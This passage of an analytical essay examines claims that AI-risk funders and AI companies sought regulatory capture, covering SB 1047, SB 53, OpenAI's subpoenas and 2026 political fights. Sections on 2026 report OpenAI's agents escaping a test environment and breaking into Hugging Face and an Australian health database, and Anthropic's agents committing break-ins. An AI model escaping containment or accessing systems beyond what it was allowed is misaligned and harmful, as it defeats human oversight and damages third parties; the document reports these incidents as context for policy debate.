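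There was less evidence about the fellows. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help draft legislation, but Bordelon did not identify any licensing clause that a fellow wrote, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow worked on the plan. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not select applicants for their belief in long-term AI risks. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing ideological diversity. The funder seems to have been looking partly for people who agreed with it, at least at the start.

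Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would put extra costs on rich companies and so help start-ups. Whether he or Raji was right depends on which developers the law covers. Requiring a licence from every AI developer would hurt small firms most, but most of them would never have to apply if the rule covered only developers of the very largest models. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic shares into his philanthropy, so the philanthropy would still benefit from the company's success but he would no longer profit personally.

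Another objection was that nobody should pay for congressional staff who work on the payer's own cause. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His wording did not distinguish the foundation from the companies it had ties to. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so. Zwetsloot argued that Congress needs technical staff so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. That argument justifies having fellows more than it justifies one donor paying for so many of them.

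Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, applied the distraction claim to Congress. He said Congress has so little patience for technology that reformers may get only "one shot".

Left-wing and right-wing outlets took up the story immediately. TYT (2023), a left-wing online news programme, described a "billionaire-backed network", while the Daily Caller News Foundation called the billionaires left-wing. In the right-wing magazine The New American, Miguel (2023) wrote that rich companies were stoking fear of AI to win policies that would help their profits. Bordelon had only reported this as a concern among critics. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

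Congress did not pass a licensing law. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship survived, and when recruiting for 2026, the institute advertised a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

RAND had a clearer effect on policy. The Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a coming White House order on AI. A spokesperson later told Fox News that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked for it, and that Matheny had no part in writing the order. Fox also reported on a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that even fairly junior government jobs carry "incredible influence". So the wish to influence policy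 was real, and some influence followed, but it didn't last, because Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

### SB 1047 and the charge against Dan Hendrycks, 2024

The next dispute was over SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, then a California state senator. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to its supporters' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, no existing model was that large. Developers would have had to test for extreme risks, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. An early version, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), also called for a public computing cluster. A company trying to keep out smaller rivals would be unlikely to want the state to provide them with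 computing power.

SB 1047 had three sponsors, California's term for outside groups that help draft and promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it. Fortune (2024) reports that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post listing supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), including groups funded by Jaan Tallinn. His reply dismissed the supporters without addressing the bill's contents.

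In July 2024, Gorrell (2024) made a more specific charge in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, an article for Pirate Wires, arguing that Dan Hendrycks could profit if the bill he had lobbied for became law. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had just announced tools for making AI systems safer. If the bill passed, developers would need evidence that their models were safe, and Gray Swan might sell them the means to produce it.

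Hendrycks answered that the bill's auditors would only check whether a company had done what it said, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires replied that an auditor would still need data, which a tool like Gray Swan's could collect. That was a fair point, since a company can gain from a regulation without doing the audits.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit rules. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, values the stake at about $20 million, though the worth of shares in such a new company is uncertain. By giving up the shares, Hendrycks lost the chance to profit from them if the bill passed. This does not prove what his earlier motives were,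 but few people who lobby for money would respond to criticism by giving the money away. Even when it was accurate, the charge concerned a private shareholding and was not evidence about whether his donors had shaped his views.

Gorrell also claimed that the Center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer there, said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The order of events partly supports Calvin. Wiener announced in 2023 that he wanted a bill on the subject before asking the Center and the other sponsors for help. The Center set up the lobbying arm partly because politicians were asking for its advice. Groups with EA money may have shaped the details a great deal, but they did not have to persuade Wiener to take an interest.

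The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024), and the Assembly passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Supporters of the capture claim had warned of a law that would crush small developers, but Newsom rejected this bill partly because it did not cover them. He did not mention the sponsors' funding, and no public evidence shows whether the attacks on that funding influenced him.

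Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53. It dropped most of the detailed technical requirements and made large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it in late September 2025.

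### David Sacks against Anthropic, 2025

Two weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are furniture and clothes, but AI systems, he wrote, turn out to be real creatures, which their makers do not fully understand.

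The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark's speech is poor evidence for the capture claim. It was alarming, but Clark did not propose licences or compulsory tests. He wanted AI companies to listen more to the public, including trade unions and religious leaders, and he urged people to force the companies, his own included, to publish data on jobs, mental health and badly behaved systems. Publishing such data would burden a company somewhat, but it is unlikely to stop a start-up from competing. A believer in the capture claim could answer that the speech was meant to create a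 mood in which stricter laws would pass, and Clark did write that a public crisis gives politicians cover for "more ambitious things".

The dates also make it hard to argue that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws. Wiener was working on AI safety in 2023, and Anthropic would not endorse his first bill as written. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, in the last week of the legislative session. It had earlier proposed a version of the bill's exemption for smaller firms, but that was a way to spare start-ups.

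Other people joined in, many with interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, a partner in a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", and Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, endorsed Sacks. According to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

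Amodei (2025) gave the fullest reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers. He put Anthropic's revenue at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold. His strongest argument was the exemption, which anyone can check. The argument about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want start-ups to buy its models but not to build competing ones.

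In November Sacks instead blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists, relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally of their spending. Roytburg reports that, as evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in much more than their AI-risk donors. For example, the Chinese government controls the press and promotes AI as a national project.

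Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. Polls on data centres support his claim.

None of this persuaded Sacks. Fortune (2026) reports that he was still accusing Dario Amodei of regulatory capture in August 2026. His colleagues were less consistent. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (the author's fiancé works at Anthropic) reports that in May 2026 officials were discussing a government review of new models before release, after Anthropic built a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

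### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, 2025

In the fourth dispute, OpenAI tried to use a court to find out who was paying its critics. Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI countersued in April 2025. That summer it sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised the plan. At least seven have said they received one, including Encode (formerly Encode Justice), the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* in The Verge.

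OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were behind the criticism. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funded them, and she wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's rivals. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Kwon played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

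Part of this was reasonable, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and a court may want to know whether a supposedly independent group is working for one side. Musk had also given money to the Future of Life Institute, at least in its early years. Encode also had a weak, indirect connection to him. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, had worked in 2024 for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Hendrycks, advised Musk's AI company. But Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff.

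OpenAI wrongly suspected that CANI, another of the groups, was linked to Musk because its head lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports the episode, along with the groups' denials of any ties to Musk or Meta.

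The requests also went beyond funding. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It requested all his private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. In a thread reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin conceded that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. He said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

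A list of a watchdog's sources would reveal little about its donors, but it would help a company learn which of its former staff were talking to the watchdog. Asking for one doesn't prove OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for more than they need. But even a routine subpoena burdens a group like Encode, which had three full-time employees and faced a company worth about half a trillion dollars.

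Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a public post that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but warned against making OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). His criticism carries extra weight because he accepted his employer's view of Musk and had something to lose by speaking. Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, also objected, but she was already a critic.

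Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied. Newsom had signed SB 53 by then, so the subpoenas did not stop the law. OpenAI also completed its restructuring that month. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas and the unusual structure of OpenAI's own foundation left other nonprofits uneasy about the company. Some of them may now avoid criticising it, but public records would not show this.

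Donors' names can help the public judge a campaign, and many AI-risk organisations could publish more of them. But when a powerful opponent demands those names along with a group's private correspondence, as in this episode, organisations that fear similar demands have a reason to disclose less.

### What the companies asked for

The capture claim predicts that leading companies will support rules that burden their smaller rivals. The table shows what the companies did before 2026.

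| Proposal | Company | Position | Changes it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for advanced AI, 2023 | OpenAI | Altman urged Congress to adopt them | |
| Federal licences for advanced AI, 2023 | Anthropic | Clark opposed them | |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed | OpenAI preferred federal rules |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Anthropic | Withheld support at first, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Fewer fixed requirements; less power for the state to act before any harm |
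| SB 1047, California, 2024 | xAI | Musk, its owner, supported it | |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic | Opposed | A federal standard first |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed | An exemption for smaller companies |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | OpenAI | Did not endorse; said it did not oppose | Credit for following federal or European rules |

The first row fits the capture claim best, because OpenAI was the market leader and licences could have protected it. But Clark opposed licences in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners", although Anthropic would probably have been one of the winners. And when California proposed a law that imposed actual duties, OpenAI opposed it. A company risks little by calling for regulation in general, so its response to a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants.

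The claim is hardest to reconcile with the history of SB 1047. An organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy helped to write the bill, and Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic. If the three had been working to one plan, Anthropic should have welcomed the bill from the start, but it asked for changes. The legislature made several of them in August 2024, dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Even then, Amodei told Newsom he was not certain the bill was worth having. He later said he had "mixed feelings" about it because precise tests would quickly go out of date, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

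Neither California bill put its main burden on small firms, since SB 1047 had a threshold of $100 million in training costs and SB 53 had one of $500 million in revenue. SB 1047 could still have hurt start-ups indirectly. If Meta had stopped giving away its models for fear of being sued, start-ups that built products on those models would have lost them. This was a serious argument against the bill, but it does not support the claim that large companies wanted the bill, since Meta opposed it.

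A narrower version of the capture claim is more plausible. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. It warned that without a law, companies might cut back on safety to compete. A company that already spends money on safety reports gains when its rivals have to write them too. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support SB 53, but the advantage was over large rivals that might cut back on safety, not over the start-ups Sacks had accused it of harming. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back the bill, which would be strange if the law benefited all of them.

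OpenAI's request on SB 53 looks more like an incumbent's attempt to protect itself. While the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined Europe's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have let OpenAI and other large developers escape the law's main requirements. Kwon said that OpenAI had only offered comments on "harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder. Companies that operate in many places have good reasons to want one set of rules, but the provision would have helped companies that already had such agreements more than a newcomer just large enough for the law to cover.

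The pattern looks more like companies seeking light rules they already meet than incumbents seeking strict rules to keep others out. Both could be called regulatory capture, since both involve a company trying to shape the law to suit itself. But they have opposite implications for AI-risk research. If companies mainly want weaker rules, people who warn about catastrophe usually make those rules harder to get.

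The evidence covers only a few proposals and companies, and public letters may differ from what lobbyists say in private. Anthropic's motives are the most uncertain, because its stated beliefs and commercial interests often favor the same policies. A rule that cost Anthropic more than its large rivals would test its sincerity better than SB 53 did.

The accusation may have affected the law. Amodei said he liked SB 53's separate treatment of small companies because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. The exemption protects start-ups, as he intended, but it also lets a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales train a very powerful model without the duties that SB 53 places on its largest competitors.

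## The disputes of 2026: data centres, calls to slow down and the White House

At the start of 2026, people who opposed data centres and people who warned that AI could cause human extinction had little to do with each other. By September the president was attacking both groups, and a memo against effective altruism was circulating in the White House.

### Data centres and violence in the spring

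That spring, pollsters and historians told the Wall Street Journal that they had hardly ever seen public opinion sour so fast. The report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes students at the University of Arizona booing Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he told them how fast AI would change their lives. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre a week earlier. About 360,000 Americans had joined Facebook groups against data centres, roughly four times as many as in December, though that count comes from organisations that oppose the industry.

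Heatmap counted a record 20 data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first quarter because of local opposition. Data Center Watch's higher count for the same months included delays.

A few people turned to violence. Someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had recently approved a data centre. Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS", and an obscene one two days later. According to a federal complaint, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April, within days of the shooting, and made threats at OpenAI's headquarters.

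The note at Gibson's house concerned a local building and did not mention the end of the world. The motive for the attack on Altman's home is less clear. A man who attacks the head of an AI company may believe that AI will kill everyone, but he may also have lost a job or hate billionaires. Two crimes by people on the fringe are also weak evidence about the 360,000 people in the Facebook groups.

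Each side blamed the other for the public mood. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, explaining the polls rather than the violence, said that people who constantly talk about AI in terms of fear "are going to drive fear". He also blamed lingering anger at social media companies, and said the industry needed to be "a lot more calibrated" in making its case. The Journal's report points to executives who announced large job cuts and gave AI as the reason. At a data-centre conference in Washington, one executive called the industry's opponents "cave people".

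Opponents of data centres rarely mention extinction when pollsters ask for their reasons, which weakens his theory that warnings caused the hostility. The theory may explain more of the general unease about AI than of the fights over data centres.

### The White House grows more cautious

During the same months, the administration began to act on some of the warnings. In March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it, because the company would not lift its limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and for weapons that operate without human involvement. By May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass that decision and use Anthropic's newest models. Officials had seen how well its Mythos model found security flaws and knew that rivals were catching up.

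The Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials were discussing an executive order that could require a government review before release. Platformer pointed out that this revived an idea from the Biden order, which Trump had revoked.

The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that David Sacks called Trump at the last minute in May and persuaded him to drop the new order. Sacks still had financial ties to a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, later got Trump to sign a more limited version. For months they met almost daily with other officials who were worried about the lack of safeguards.

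No AI-risk donor pays Wiles or Bessent, so their concern is some evidence against the bias claim. But in May officials mainly feared that someone might use AI to break into computers, and a person can fear that without expecting AI to escape human control.

### From the Hugging Face breach to Amodei's essay

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the breach when he introduced his AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day.

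On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down "automated AI development", the use of AI to build better AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Coefficient's grants, published a 91-page investigation of the breach on 26 August.

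Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two weeks later. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement to slow down more achievable. Twenty-seven members of Congress had reposted his thread by the time it reached 175 million views.

On 12 September, three days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described both the dangers and the great benefits of AI, and asked American companies and the government to coordinate on a slower pace. Within hours, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, broadly agreed.

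Amodei's call carried more political weight than the employees' letter because he ran one of the companies that would have to slow down. The call also made him an easy target for anyone who already suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that favoured it.

### The attack on effective altruism

Trump rejected the call at once. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September. According to Scribner, Trump compared fears about AI to the investigation of his ties to Russia and to his impeachments. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

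The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer notes that Emil Michael was apparently the first official to publicly connect Amodei's call with effective altruism, in a Fox News interview on 15 September. Later posts included a promise that the United States would never be an effective-altruist country, and the defense secretary spoke of "defective altruism". On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

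A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) first reported the White House memo in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, presenting it as part of an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". According to Singer, who quotes the report, a political adviser to Trump wrote the memo, which was titled as an opposition-research file, a collection of damaging material about a political opponent. According to Yáñez-Richards, the memo described effective altruism as "globalist" and cult-like and accused it of putting "shrimp over families", presumably because the movement also cares about animals.

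The memo presents Singer as an intellectual forerunner of the movement and includes his most controversial statements on other subjects. He objects that it never shows that those statements influenced effective altruism. They have even less to do with whether AI is dangerous. A campaign adviser collects such material because voters may dislike it, so the memo is useful as a guide to the administration's strategy but has little value as evidence about AI research.

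The hostility had begun before Coxon and Amodei spoke. Sacks had made his accusation about money the previous November, and on 30 July Pirate Wires republished an essay that attacked effective altruism for denying that a parent should value her own child above a stranger. The September campaign gave these complaints the government's backing.

Vice President JD Vance instead asked why the largest AI companies wanted the government to regulate them and suggested that the call to slow down might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competition. He had hinted at this in a Paris speech in February 2025. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI-risk organisations, went further and accused Amodei of trying to build a cartel. It described his proposals as outside monitors, restrictions on development, government intervention and eventually an agreement that included China. It predicted that small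 companies could not afford to comply.

As with the licences proposed in 2023, the effect on small companies would depend on which developers the rules covered, and an essay does not settle that. A limit on only the most advanced models would first affect Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta could use the time to catch up.

Opponents of a slowdown had interests too. Nvidia sells AI chips, and companies would need fewer of them if they trained models more slowly. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, advised Trump against an industry-funded regulator, and Trump dropped the idea. The Daily Beast reports that Musk also lobbied against the regulator, although he had endorsed the general aim of Amodei's essay.

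The attack didn't make the left defend effective altruism. Futrelle argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation, 2026) that the movement had far worse excesses than worrying about AI. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* accepted that some of the movement's donors fund worthy projects but accused it of giving rich men a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power.

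### The claim of a coordinated campaign

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper at the university, made the most detailed accusation. It claimed that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown, and had used the breach, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to carry it out. This goes beyond Sacks's claim about money by alleging a coordinated series of steps.

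The table separates the facts in the article that outsiders could check from the conclusions it draws.

| Event in 2026 | What the Stanford Review reports | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress, 23 July | Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's contributors and first among Obernolte's | Friendly politicians were ready to act |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Guidelight and Encode supported it; their leaders or funders have ties to effective altruism | The movement organised the employees' protest |
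| METR and Redwood report, 26 August | Its authors had worked for, or belonged to, groups linked to the movement | The report prepared the ground for later steps |
| Coxon's resignation, September | A newspaper interview appeared 18 minutes before his thread | The publicity was planned by the movement |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | It came after all of these | It completed the campaign |

Some of the links are substantial. The letter acknowledged help from Guidelight and Encode, and Encode receives money from the Future of Life Institute and from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. People who shared funders and former employers therefore helped organise at least one part of the call for a slowdown.

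The Review's other links are weak. They include accounts on an effective-altruist web forum, marriages, a shared house and even who once dated whom. The Review also says that Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to a political committee funded mostly by Public First, and that Public First's main funder is Anthropic. But Anthropic had supplied only about a quarter of Public First Action's money by the end of June.

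American law also bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress. Contributor rankings such as the one for Lieu normally add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee, so the ranking does not show that Anthropic paid for a bill. Obernolte's bill was an amended version, which suggests he had started work on it before the breach.

Even the stronger links are weaker evidence of coordination than they seem. Coefficient and Tallinn supply so much of the field's money that almost any group of people who work on AI risk will share funders, even if they have never met. The links would be stronger evidence if the Review had found them among people with no professional reason to care about AI.

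The same method could produce a case against the Review. Peter Thiel co-founded both the newspaper and Palantir, whose chief technology officer has compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The connection is real, but it doesn't show that Palantir had anything to do with the article.

Coxon's case is the best evidence of planning. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted his thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The Wall Street Journal must have interviewed Coxon beforehand, and someone probably told Calvin and Kokotajlo that the thread was coming. Within two days Coxon had also appeared on Fox News, CBS News and MSNBC.

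So Coxon probably had help with publicity. Whistleblowers often arrange an interview in advance, because a stranger with no followers would otherwise reach nobody. Such an arrangement does not connect him to the July letter or to Amodei's essay. His thread also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which would be strange if he were helping a campaign led by its chief executive.

The supposed participants also had no history of working together. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode in 2025 to find out who was paying for the group's criticism, yet the Review treats Encode's letter and Altman's endorsement as parts of the same effort.

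The biggest problem for the theory is that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which no campaigner could have scheduled. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI chose METR and Redwood to examine it. The disclosure hurt OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, records that California's attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena and a legal advocacy group sued it, while the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

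The incidents continued after Coxon resigned. Reports in September said that OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government health database, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own agents. On 28 September OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model because the model had appeared too dangerous in testing. A company could get publicity without attracting investigators, which counts against defending the capture claim on the grounds that such news advertises how powerful the products are.

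The Review seems to accept that the breach happened. It accuses effective altruists of having "manipulated" the event afterwards, which is a weaker charge than that they planned a crisis. Campaign groups of every kind keep proposals ready and bring them out when an event makes people listen, as opponents of nuclear power did after reactor accidents. This is manipulation only if the group misrepresents the event, and the Review identifies no false statement in the METR and Redwood report.

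The order of events doesn't support the theory either. A serious breach would likely lead to bills, a letter, an investigation, a resignation and an essay even if nobody coordinated them. The phrase "pace the frontier" appears in both the letter and Amodei's title, so he had probably read the letter, which 1,300 people in his industry had signed.

Private messages could settle much of this. A draft of the letter dated before the breach would show that its organisers had been waiting for an occasion, which is plausible given how quickly they collected 1,300 signatures. A message in which Coxon, Encode and Amodei agreed on dates would support the stronger claim. The Review published no such draft or message. It ended by questioning the movement's "ultimate motives" without saying what they were, and acknowledged that the proposed slowdown might reduce the danger.

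### The replies

Singer answered that effective altruism aims to save lives and reduce suffering. He writes that in a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement, 61 per cent would have put its resources into relieving present suffering and 35 per cent into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He says he has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, but now thinks that extreme harm from AI is no longer a distant concern. A prominent supporter of the movement can evidently disagree publicly with its donors about AI.

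Jamil (2026) posted a second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, on his newsletter on 20 October, writing in Singer's voice. It argues that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that the recent break-ins proved them right. It also claims that most people who know the movement's ideas support it. Few Americans know those ideas well, and those who do may have sought them out because they already found them appealing.

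Both replies emphasise how many lives the movement saves. Singer's article says that donors have directed over $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, while the newsletter gives $1.4 billion. Both say the money has saved more than 340,000 lives, which works out at about $7,600 per life on Singer's figure and about $4,100 on the newsletter's. Saving lives at either cost would be impressive, but it doesn't show whether donors have biased research on AI.

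The newsletter also mentions that The Economist called effective altruism this century's biggest idea. But the article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It credits effective altruists with foreseeing how fast AI would improve, but says they probably sped up the race they feared by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. It interprets the administration's attacks as a sign of the movement's influence.

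Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism offered a more modest defence, telling AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them sincerely. He acknowledged that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but denied that effective altruism and AI safety are the same thing. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, though this means its story sometimes goes untold. The lack of a leader makes a centrally directed plot less likely, but people can still coordinate through friends and shared funders.

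Anthropic answers the charge of self-interest by calling for more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. At the United Nations Security Council in September, Amodei and Altman said that no state or company could manage the risks alone and supported international safeguards. AFP reports that Amodei is considered a key figure in the early days of effective altruism, though he now distances himself from the movement.

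None of these replies addresses what Encode knew about Coxon's plans. That part of the Review's claim would be the easiest to clear up, because only a few people would have to describe their conversations.

### Polls before and after September

Americans already wanted AI to slow down before the events of September. The questions in the polls below differ, so the table can't show how much opinion changed.

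| When | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 66% agreed that AI development should slow down (Ipsos) | Singer |
| Spring 2026 | About 30% of Democrats, half of Republicans and 77% of technology founders wanted AI innovation to go as fast as possible | To Vima |
| After Coxon's resignation | 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | thezvi |
| After Coxon's resignation | 80% thought it likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years | thezvi |
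| Autumn 2026 | Nearly 80% favoured slowing or stopping AI development | thezvi |
| By 20 October 2026 | More than two-thirds were concerned about how fast AI was developing (Quinnipiac) | Jamil |

The 14-point difference between the first and fifth rows may come from the wording, because the later question also let people answer "stop". The betting site Polymarket, which publicised the later result, did not name the pollster in its post.

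Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is, is better documented. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tracks the salience of 39 political issues, and by the spring AI's had risen faster than any other issue's over the previous year. David Shor of Blue Rose then reported that it had risen as much in one week of September as in the whole year before. AI still ranked only 22nd, about level with crime. Mowshowitz, who wants voters to care about AI risk, said AI's salience was still low and doubted that the full shift in opinion would last once people thought harder about the issue.

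The spring poll found that Republicans were about 20 points more likely than Democrats to want AI to go as fast as possible, so the parties already differed on speed months before the Defense Department mentioned effective altruism. Shor reported large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even among people reminded of the risk from China, but gave no separate figures for Republicans and Democrats. Without polls that asked the same question before and after September, nobody can say whether the gap between the parties widened.

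### What the attacks may have done

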